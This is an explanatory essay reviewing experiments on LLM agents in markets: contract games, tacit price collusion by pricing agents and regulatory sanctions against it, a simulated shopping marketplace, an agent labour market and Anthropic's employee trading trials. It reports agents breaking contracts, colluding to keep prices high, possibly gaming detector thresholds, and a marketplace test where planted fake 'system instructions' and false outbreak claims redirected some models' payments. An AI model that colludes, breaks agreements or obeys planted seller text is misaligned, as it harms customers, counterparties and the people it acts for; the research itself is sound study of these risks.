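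In chicken, a suggestion can be enough to coordinate the players, because a driver who expects the other to keep going straight does best to swerve, but in the prisoner's dilemma a player does better by defecting whatever anyone suggests. Huh and Mohapatra's designer got two players to cooperate in that game, but one of them was instructed to seek an efficient outcome, not to maximise its own payoff. Telling the players each other's goals had a similar effect without a designer. The designer could also read both players' private information and edit their instructions, which rival firms would be unlikely to allow. Huh and Mohapatra call their approach "bare-bone" and leave changes to the payoffs for future work.

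### Contracts without an enforcer

In CoopEval, enforcement is free and never fails. In the kitchen, a contract raises each flatmate's payoff from 1 to 3, so it is worth having only if enforcing it lowers each payoff by less than 2. If a lone defector must pay 3 when caught, cleaning is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above two thirds. A payment of 10 would lower that threshold to one fifth, but a flatmate wrongly found to have defected would then lose more than three weeks of clean kitchens are worth.

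Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied contracts without any enforcement. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract, then carry it out over several weeks while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling agents not to break their contracts, or describing institutional penalties to them, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less.

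The contracts were often poor. When conditions were very uncertain, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple bargaining program did better. Unless prompted, the agents didn't include terms for what should happen if something went wrong. This is a serious weakness in contracts written as code, because a program carries out its terms even in situations nobody considered.

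Another risk is *hold-up*, in which one party invests first and the other then demands better terms. A contract can protect the investor by including an option to trade on agreed terms. In an experiment with people, such an option raised investment even though the parties could renegotiate it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that such an option did not protect investment between two AI agents. Designers therefore can't assume that a contract that works for people will work for the agents that replace them.

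Contracts also depend on terms that somebody can verify. Tewolde gives the example of flatmates who agree that anyone who fails to clean up must pay for the next cleaning service. They would still have to agree on what counts as clean. This question doesn't arise in CoopEval, where the software records each action as either cooperation or defection. Wyse and colleagues report that a judge model interpreted their contracts with high accuracy, but it only had to decide whether a move on a small grid fell within the agreement. Reputation has a similar problem because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, everyone who sees a dispute in a player's record has to judge it correctly.

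Finally, the players in CoopEval know everyone's payoffs as exact numbers. Suppose Ben gets 5.5 from being the only one to leave a mess, but Ana believes it is 5 and they agree on a payment of 2.25. He gets 3.25 by leaving a mess and 3 by cleaning, so he leaves a mess and Ana is worse off. A payment of 3 would cover Ana's whole loss and work in either case, but only Ana knows what her loss is. The bicycle sale assumed the opposite, private values and perfect commitment, and still lost 16% of the possible gains. Most real agreements have both private values and imperfect commitment. Sajja and colleagues come closer to this, because their customer and supplier have private information and may break the contract.

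The researchers acknowledge many of these limits. Tewolde and colleagues note that players often can't transfer payoffs, for instance when an object has sentimental value to its owner. Wyse and colleagues leave the costs of making contracts and different kinds of enforcement to future work. Tewolde proposes giving each mechanism a "mechanism card" that lists the infrastructure it needs, its theoretical guarantees and its observed failures, like those AI companies publish for their models. He also plans to test mechanisms in richer settings and against deceptive opponents.

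He and his colleagues also warn that cooperation among agents can harm people outside the game. In CoopEval's version of the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices and get the full score for cooperation when both charge the highest price. The game leaves out the customers who would have to pay it.

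## Collusion between firms: written prohibitions and enforced sanctions

When cooperation between sellers keeps prices high, a competition regulator wants rules under which each firm does better by not cooperating, the opposite of the kitchen contract. If language models run the firms, the easiest such rule to impose is a sentence in the prompt telling them not to collude. A 2026 experiment compared this kind of written prohibition with automatic fines.

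### What collusion is worth

In a *Cournot market*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price in pounds is 12 minus their total output in units. If one firm makes 4 units, the other earns *q*(8 − *q*) pounds from making *q* units, which is highest when *q* is 4. When the firms compete, each therefore makes 4 units, the price is £4 and each earns a profit of £16.

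If the firms agree to make 3 units each, the price rises to £6 and each earns £18. Together they gain £4, while the value customers get beyond what they pay falls by £14, from £32 to £18.

Each firm is tempted to cheat. If one makes 3 units, the other does best to make 4.5, which brings the price to £4.50 and earns the cheat £20.25. Meeting every week can hold the agreement together, as it could for the flatmates. Cheating gains a firm £2.25 now but loses it £2 in every later week, so collusion can last if the chance of another week is at least 53%.

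Suppose a regulator fines firms that collude. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fine. If it is above £2 a week, each firm earns less by colluding than the £16 it could earn by competing. A regulator who catches collusion one week in four therefore needs a fine above £8. A smaller penalty can still help. With an expected penalty of £1 a week, collusion lasts only if the chance of another week is at least 76%, assuming that a firm escapes the fine in the week it cheats.

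### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate. Each product cost $1 to make. Competing firms would charge $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92.

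The prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. One version added that they should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. They averaged $1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were significantly higher with the profitability prompt, where total profits came close to a monopolist's.

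The agents' notes suggested that they were avoiding price wars. To test this, Fish and her co-authors rewound the games, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. The researchers also told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion by making future retaliation matter less. The average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. When the researchers repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79.

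Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment using DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same prompts and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profitability prompt, but in only 29% with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was below the competitive level. It is also less clear what explains the high prices. In the original study, agents with the profitability prompt responded more strongly to a rival's last price, as they would if the threat of retaliation were keeping prices up. In Garra's runs, the agents with the lower prices responded more strongly.

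### A public graph of permitted moves

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in a theory paper, *Institutional AI*, that written instructions are unreliable when agents gain by breaking them, and that designers should change the incentives. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) test this idea in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, by putting firms run by language models into a Cournot market with two products.

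The market comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which firms run by LLM agents divided the products between them without being told to. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Each firm can make up to 100 units a round, and each product's price is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the two firms make.

The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, firms had no governance and tried to maximise long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that someone might be monitoring, but firms that disobeyed faced no penalty.

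The third regime used a *governance graph*, a published list of the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them. A detector program looked for four signals in the public data: firms changing output in the same direction at once, outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A second program then moved firms between states, and could make only the moves in the graph. Unlike the contracts in the previous section, which players proposed and could refuse, the graph was imposed on the firms.

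| Move | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Active to Warning | The detector finds a probable violation | A public notice, with no fine |
| Warning to Active | The warning expires | The firm regains good standing |
| Warning to Fined | The problem continues | The firm loses 35% of the round's profit, and at least $200 |
| Fined to a higher fine | More violations | The rate rises to 75%, then 100% |
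| Fined to Active | The firm's record becomes clean | Fines stop |
| Fined to Credited, then Active | Two clean rounds earn a credit, which the firm spends | The fine drops one level, and a short rehabilitation period follows |
| Fined to Suspended | Coordination persists | The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Suspended to Active | The period ends | The firm can produce again |

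Every round, each firm's prompt included a notice with the firm's status, its rival's status and instructions on how to recover. In one run, both firms were under review in round 5, and their notices included an instruction to diversify across products.

### Fewer divided markets

The players were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

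| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (standard deviation) | 3.10 (1.06) | 3.02 (1.05) | 1.82 (0.93) |
| Runs scored as severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Compared with no governance, the graph lowered the average score by 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 if the runs are independent. Runs of the same pairing may produce similar scores, so the researchers also compared the averages of the six pairings. All six improved, which gives a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings.

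The written prohibition lowered the score by only 0.08, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. Its effect seemed to vary by model. Grok's average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

### Divided markets and high prices

The score measures how firms divide the market, not what customers pay. The table shows the score for five possible outcomes, calculated from the experiment's demand and costs on the assumption that both firms behave alike.

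| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm per round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competitive equilibrium) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 38.2 and 21.8 (both products cut by 18%) | $70.00 | $1,582 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (most profitable division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 100 and 0 | $50.00 | $1,000 | 4 |

Two firms that both cut output by 18% would charge the monopoly price but score 0, because the score depends only on proportions. Two firms that each made 100 units of their cheaper product would score 4, although this is the best outcome for customers and firms combined. Firms in the original study often settled close to the fourth row, where customers pay less than under competition.

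The graph clearly made firms specialise less, but we don't know whether it helped customers, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report prices or total output and their profit figures are inconclusive. Two competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round, so they would take 27.6 rounds to earn the $79,829 that the ungoverned firms made. The paper doesn't give the length of a run, but each firm's prompt covered the last 30 rounds of history, and runs in the original study lasted 50. If these runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the ungoverned firms, which were supposedly colluding, earned less than they would have by competing.

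### Changed incentives or a stronger instruction

The fines were large enough to make collusion unprofitable if the detector caught it often enough. Each firm earns $356 more per round by dividing the market in the most profitable way than by competing. The lowest fine would take $630 of the firm's $1,800 profit, which removes that gain if the detector catches at least 56% of rounds. The highest fine removes it if the detector catches at least 20%.

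But every notice also gave the firms feedback on how they were doing and a new instruction to diversify and avoid specialising, which is almost exactly what the score measures. The written prohibition gave no such feedback. A firm that followed the latest advice in its prompt would have improved its score even if nobody had collected the fines.

Separating these explanations would require two more regimes, one with the notices but no deductions and one with the deductions but no notices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied settings including how prominently the notices displayed fines and how quickly firms earned credits, but they don't report the results. They used these tests to choose the final graph, then collected new runs for the comparison. They don't describe testing different wordings of the prohibition, so a better-written one might have been more effective.

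The record of sanctions doesn't settle it either. In the supply-chain example, a fee of 5 worked without anyone paying it, because both firms changed their behaviour. Here the program issued 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions in 90 runs. The firms may still have been learning what would trigger a sanction, or some may have preferred to pay the fines.

Garra's experiment comes closer to separating the effect of financial penalties from that of written warnings. In one version, the prompt warned agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, but the software never imposed any. In another, the software reduced the agents' profits when prices stayed high, without telling them why. Under the profitability prompt, prices averaged $1.73 with neither measure, $1.58 with the warning and $1.51 with the hidden penalty. A search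 of the agents' plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

So a penalty can apparently work without an instruction, at least when a model has 300 rounds to learn from its profits. The evidence that it works better than a warning is weak. Each average comes from seven runs, and prices ended above the competitive level in six runs with the warning and three with the penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning also seems to have done more than the longer prohibition in the Cournot market, so these results don't show that written instructions are ineffective in general.

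### False alarms, evasion and checking the monitor

A detector that makes mistakes weakens the incentive to compete. Suppose the regulator in the £12 market fines colluding firms in half of all weeks, but also fines competing firms in a quarter of them. Only the difference between these two rates deters collusion, so the fine has to exceed £8, compared with £4 if there were no false alarms, and innocent firms pay more than £2 a week on average. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false alarms rare, accepting that the detector would miss some early collusion, but they give no error rates. Some sanctions could also hurt customers, because suspending one of two firms leaves the other with a monopoly.

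Firms could also learn to avoid the signals. The 18% cut in the table would leave both firms' market shares and specialisation at competitive levels, and a gradual cut might not register as a simultaneous change either. The researchers acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds and propose searching for loopholes in later work.

Garra's penalty would catch that cut because it depends on the price. But the chance of detection stays at 2% until the average price is a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so two agents that discovered this could hold their prices at about $1.56. The regulator also has to know the competitive price, which depends on the firms' costs. The experimenters set those costs, but a real regulator would have to ask the firms, which would have a reason to exaggerate them.

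The governance graph partly answers the question of who monitors the monitor, because outsiders can check whether the program followed its rules. The rules are public, the program logs every move it makes or refuses, and a digital fingerprint links each log entry to the version of the rules in force. The detector is ordinary code, not a language model, so a firm can't escape a fine through persuasion. These safeguards don't show that the thresholds are sensible, or stop whoever sets them from favouring one firm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave safe rule changes and the separation of powers among those who run the system to future research.

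Adding a competitor requires no detector. Garra also tried a third seller that chose prices at random between about $1.43 and $1.52. The two agents' average price fell to $1.33 with the profitability prompt and $1.29 with the undercutting prompt, both below the $1.39 that theory predicts for competing firms in that market. Part of this fall comes from ordinary competition, since customers had another product to buy. In a real market, somebody would have to make and sell that product.

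## A simulated marketplace for shopping agents

In the pricing experiments, a formula determined how much each seller sold. When people send agents to shop for them, sales also depend on which sellers an agent finds, which ones it contacts and when it stops looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole process from search to payment, with language models acting for both customers and businesses.

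### Ordering a plate of flautas

A customer's agent can search a catalogue, write to businesses and pay. A business's agent can answer questions and send a proposal that lists items and a price, but it can't search for customers. At first the customer's agent doesn't know which businesses can meet the customer's request or at what price, and the business's agent doesn't know the customer's budget, so they have to ask.

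The customers and businesses are fictional. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. One customer, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A program gave each customer some businesses that sell the items they want at randomly drawn prices, but only some of these businesses also offer the extras they want.

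A customer's gain from a purchase is

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where *P* is the price, *V* is twice the average price of the items, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. Alice gains $12 by paying $10 at a suitable restaurant, and loses $9 by paying $9 at one without live music. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains and call the total consumer welfare. In the bicycle sale, payments cancelled out of the total, but here a lower price counts as an improvement even though the restaurant loses the same amount.

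The agents were compared with three simple shoppers who already have some of the information. The first picks at random among restaurants that serve flautas, the second picks the cheapest of those, and the third picks at random among those that also have the required seating and music. The best possible shopper picks the cheapest restaurant that meets every requirement.

With a realistic search tool, agents wrote their own queries and received ten results per page. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 all beat the first two shoppers but not the one who knew about the extras. When the researchers replaced this tool with one that always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the best possible result, so their main obstacle had been finding the right businesses. Smaller open models varied more. GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant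 market, while Qwen3-14b often stopped without paying or bought from several businesses for no clear reason.

### More options, worse choices

Longer lists of search results reduced consumer welfare in this market, even though an agent can read a hundred results faster than a person can read three. The table shows consumer welfare in the larger restaurant market, where the best possible total was about $2,200. The dollar figures are approximate and come from a blog post about Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*.

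| Model | Welfare with 3 search results | Fall with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | $2,000 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | 4% |

Gemini wrote to every business it was shown, but most models contacted only a small fraction of a long list. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose proposals then arrived early, and that agents tended to accept early proposals.

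### The first offer wins

The researchers also recorded which proposal each agent accepted, by order of arrival.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, and even then it accepted 60% of first proposals and 13.3% of third ones.

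Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The preference is clear, but the ratio is not well measured. Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model, so 6.7% would be a single purchase. Bansal and colleagues also conclude that speed beat quality, but they don't report whether the competing proposals differed in price or quality. If they didn't, an agent lost nothing by taking the first proposal.

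In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, a model must pass a check for bias toward the first proposal before the researchers draw conclusions about its preferences. If an agent always takes the first proposal, its choices don't show how it weighs price against quality. First offers can also influence the other side of a market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* reports that in double auctions, the side that moved second opened close to the first offer, although no rule required this.

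### Three sellers and a waiting period

The harm this habit does depends on the platform's rules. Suppose a meal is worth £22 to Ana and three restaurants can supply it.

| Restaurant | Reply time | Price | Cost of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronto | 1 second | £14 | £8 |
| Sol | 5 seconds | £11 | £7 |
| Luna | 20 seconds | £9 | £6 |

If the platform shows proposals as they arrive and Ana's agent takes the first, she buys from Pronto and gains £8. Luna can't win her order by cutting its price. But if Luna could reply in half a second by spending £3 an order on faster software, it could charge £14 like Pronto and keep £5, though Ana would get nothing for the £3. Pronto could raise its price to £21 and still win as long as it replied first.

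Now suppose the platform holds all proposals for 30 seconds and then reveals them together. Replying in one second no longer helps. If the agent picks the cheapest proposal, Ana buys from Luna and gains £13. Sol can cut its price to try to beat Luna's, but not below its own cost of £7, so Luna can keep the order by charging just under £7. Ana's gain then rises to about £15.

This works only if the agent compares the proposals. If it takes the first one in a randomly ordered list, the winner is random and sellers still have no reason to cut prices. When Bansal and colleagues put three identical businesses in different positions in the search results, the stronger models chose among them about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the last one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, found a strong bias towards options that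 came first. The platform could list the cheapest proposal first, but sellers might then cut quality to offer the lowest price.

Bansal and colleagues varied the search method and the number of results. They say that small changes to a market's procedures can make a meaningful difference and call for repeated experiments, but they didn't test or specifically propose a waiting period. Their businesses didn't learn from one sale to the next, so the race for speed is a prediction rather than an observed result. Chupilkin's trading experiment gives some indirect support for collecting offers. Its agents realised more of the possible gains when a call market gathered sealed prices than when they could accept offers one by one. But a central procedure chose the trades in the call market, so the agents didn't have to compare offers themselves.

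### Fake awards and planted instructions

Businesses in the marketplace write their own descriptions, and the researchers had some of them claim awards they hadn't won, quote invented customers or falsely warn of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others tried *prompt injection*, which means planting text that looks like instructions to the agent's model. In the basic version, a restaurant added a fake "system instruction" to always choose that restaurant. In a stronger version, the restaurant claimed that an E. coli outbreak had closed one rival and that the FBI was investigating the others.

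Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini resisted everything except the stronger injection, which had some effect in the restaurant market. Injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B. False awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B. The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but in a blog post caption Microsoft describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

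A platform could protect agents from manipulation without waiting for better models. It could verify awards itself, or supply menus and prices as data and keep sellers' free text away from the agent. Bansal and colleagues say that trust systems become essential when agents are open to manipulation, but they didn't test one. Removing the text wouldn't make customers worse off in their simulation, because a customer's gain depends only on items, extras and price. Real diners might also want to know about genuine awards, which don't affect that gain.

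*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures this kind of influence in dollars. If an agent is equally likely to choose a plain kettle at $20 and one labelled "bestseller" at $23, the label offsets $3. The figure depends on how strongly both the label and the price affect the agent's choice. If the label adds six points to the agent's score for a kettle and each extra dollar subtracts two, the label offsets $3. If each extra dollar subtracts only half a point, the same label offsets $12. The dollar figures alone therefore don't show which model is easiest to influence.

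### A labour market for agents

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hire one another for work such as data analysis and document editing. The agents use five inexpensive models, and each has one of five skills. An agent receives tasks from its principal that it can't do itself, so it invites sealed bids from the others. It chooses a contractor, inspects the finished work and pays between half and all of the bid. Every six rounds, the software removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest.

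Diagon's software can also assign work directly or let a third party settle payments, but the experiments compare only this market with every agent doing its own tasks. The market produced better work, and its surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the computing cost, was 1.58 times as high per completed task. Wealth was also more equal. These differences may have arisen because tasks reached agents with the right skills, but the two arrangements also differ in other ways, including how agents get paid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The surplus figure also leaves out any tasks that nobody completed.

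Agents use computing power for every decision about bidding, hiring or paying, so even deals between agents have a cost. Liu and colleagues found that contracts for a single task weren't worth making, so each contract covered ten. For example, if a task is worth 20 cents and costs 2 cents to do, and the two agents spend 30 cents arranging a contract, they lose 12 cents on a contract for one task but earn $1.50 on a contract for ten. Agents may lower the transaction costs Coase described, but in this market those costs were still high enough to rule out small trades.

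Agents did not pay reliably. They could recognise excellent work and complete failures, but they judged mediocre work poorly, and they underpaid for 14% of the work that met an objective standard. Agents with a record of paying well tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market eventually marginalises bad payers. But an agent that chooses good contractors will have more reason to pay in full and will also earn more from its principal, so skill at hiring could also explain the correlation.

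They then changed one condition at a time. When agents could see which model their trading partners used, they traded much less with agents that ran on other models, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. Replacing agents six times as fast lowered both quality and wealth. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce payment problems.

### When one rule depends on another

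Liu and colleagues conclude that designers need to test whole markets, because a local change can have wide effects. Revealing identities split the market into groups, even though it sounds like a way to make agents more accountable. But changing one condition at a time can't show whether one rule's effect depends on another, so designers also need to test the rules together.

Suppose Ana's agent can get either a short list of three restaurants, two of them suitable, or a long list that adds nine more, only one of them suitable. That added suitable restaurant charges £8, and all the others charge £11. The agent writes to every restaurant on its list, and the proposals arrive in random order. A suitable meal is still worth £22 to Ana, and an unsuitable one is worth nothing. The table shows her average gain.

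| | Agent takes the first proposal | Agent waits and compares |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | £3.67 | £11 |
| Long list | −£5.25 | £14 |

Long lists help only when the agent waits, so a designer who tested them with an agent that takes the first proposal would reject them. Similarly, testing waiting with only the short list would understate its benefit, which is £7.33 with the short list and £19.25 with the long one. An agent that gets confused by twelve proposals would gain less. Bansal and colleagues suspect a similar interaction between long lists and early acceptance in their own market, but they didn't run the combinations that would confirm it. Ten rules that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, so a designer usually has to guess which rules are likely to affect one another.

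### When everyone sends an agent

A rule can also work when a few customers use agents but fail when everyone does. If 100 customers' agents each write to 100 of the 300 businesses, as Gemini did with long lists, each business has to answer about 33 customers on average. Bansal and colleagues' welfare measure does not account for the work of answering them.

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a blog essay by two people, explores this problem with its own simulation of customers looking for contractors. Each customer has six weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about six qualities in a contractor. The platform doesn't see the weights and has to infer them from either a standard form or a written description.

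A match's score is the sum of each weight times the contractor's rating on that quality, minus the cost of searching. Suppose there are only two qualities, and a customer puts a weight of 0.7 on taste and 0.3 on punctuality. A contractor rated 0.9 on taste and 0.2 on punctuality would score 0.69 before the search cost is subtracted. If the form asks only about punctuality, the platform might send a contractor who arrives on time but builds a kitchen the customer doesn't want.

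Using a language model to interpret what customers wanted improved the matches. Most of the improvement came from extracting more information from the written description, and follow-up questions added little, which surprised the bloggers. Better information also made centralized matching by the platform more worthwhile, especially when each message took a lot of attention. When a description couldn't capture what customers wanted, letting them search for themselves worked better. The essay also cites Annie Liang's theoretical result that, when personalities are complex enough, meeting two people in person beats searching among unlimited AI representations of people.

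When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and welfare fell by 88%. If these figures share a baseline, contractors went from answering 48 of every 100 requests to 10 of every 500, so they answered fewer requests in total. This is a social dilemma like overfishing, since each extra message takes the sender almost no effort but uses up contractors' attention, which all customers share.

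As a remedy, the bloggers introduced money and a central exchange, so that agents could show how much they wanted a match. One hundred customers and 100 contractors can form 10,000 pairs, but an exchange needs to communicate with only 200 parties. Prices recovered most of the lost welfare in the simulation, though the essay gives no exact figure. In a real market, prices would also favour customers with more money, who could outbid someone who needs the contractor more.

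### Customers who know exactly what they want

Customers in Magentic Marketplace can't ask for the wrong thing, though agents can fail to find what they asked for. Alice's request for flautas, outdoor seating and live music, for example, lists everything that affects her gain. A real customer might forget to mention a nut allergy, or change her order after seeing the menu. She might also accept recorded music if the food was good, but under the all-or-nothing scoring that would be a complete failure.

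Language models also wrote the requests and the business descriptions, and their tidy sentences may be easier for another model to interpret than a person's hurried message. The bloggers tested uncertain preferences by adding random noise to the customers' weights, and moderate noise made little difference. But random noise tends to average out, whereas people may leave out the same important things every time because they seem too obvious to mention.

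The principals in Diagon are software that assigns tasks and pays rewards, so Diagon can't measure whether a principal would find a report useless even though it answered the question. Measuring this requires a market with human principals.

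## Trades made for real people: Project Deal and Project Swap

Anthropic has run two markets in which its Claude models traded on behalf of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first, in which agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling the belongings of people in the San Francisco office. Its *Project Swap* (2026) describes the second, in which agents exchanged books for employees in six offices. The agents' choices had real consequences for these employees, so their opinions could reveal failures that a fictional customer's can't.

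### Four copies of one market

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers and gave each a budget of $100, which it paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. One volunteer wanted to open with very low offers, another asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy, and a third wanted a friendly agent because the other traders were colleagues.

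The agents then met in a Slack channel. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary English with no set procedure and never checked with their principals, even before agreeing to a sale.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at that point. In runs B and C, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People exchanged only the goods traded in run A, but they didn't learn which run was real until they had completed a survey about all four.

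Run A produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Anthropic's own account attributes the 186 deals to run A, and a footnote gives 782 for all four runs. The dollar total also fits run A alone, since 782 deals at the overall average of $20.05 would come to almost $15,700. Press accounts didn't make clear that the 186 deals came from only one of the four markets. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* gives the figure before it introduces the four markets and doesn't say which it belongs to, while Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* omits the other three.

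The $4,000 is the total that buyers paid, and it doesn't measure how much anyone gained. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but didn't know he had one, and the purchase still counts towards the total. Another employee told her agent it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf.

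### The price of a weaker agent

In runs B and C, Anthropic randomly assigned people Opus or Haiku, so it could compare the same person's results with each model. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For comparison, the average person in run A took part in 5.4 deals, counting purchases and sales.

Opus also got better prices. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once by Opus and once by Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A larger comparison covered all items that sold at least twice across the four runs and also accounted for the buyer's model. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The estimates may be somewhat high, because they cover only completed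 deals and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

Most of this advantage depends on the other side having a weaker agent. By these estimates, if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the sellers' agents would raise the average price by $2.68 and the buyers' agents would lower it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. Each person would have a reason to pay for the stronger model, but once everyone had it, they would all be paying for almost no change in price. That would be another social dilemma, unless stronger agents also find worthwhile trades that weaker ones miss.

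The two extra deals per person suggest they might, but an Opus agent may have bought things that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought. The totals don't show an obvious increase. Run A, with Opus throughout, had 186 deals, and the other three runs, one of which was also all Opus, averaged 199.

Instructions seemed to matter much less. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these people had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, which could also easily be chance.

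This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because people chose their own instructions. If those who wanted hard bargaining also tended to own things that were difficult to sell, the comparison could hide a real benefit of hard bargaining. An asking price is also a kind of instruction, and it accounted for most of the $6. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with that of Imas, Lee and Misra, who found in 2025 that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents do.

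### What participants noticed

The survey asked people to rank the bundles of items they had bought and sold in the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split that uneven would often happen by chance. People were also about equally satisfied with the deals made by each model.

They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 is the fairest score. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Futurism misread scores of around 4 as a sign that the agents struggled to get good deals.

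Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model were worse off and didn't seem to notice. But with a sample of only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a real preference. If 65% of people in this position preferred their Opus result, a sample that size would show a statistically significant majority only about 31% of the time.

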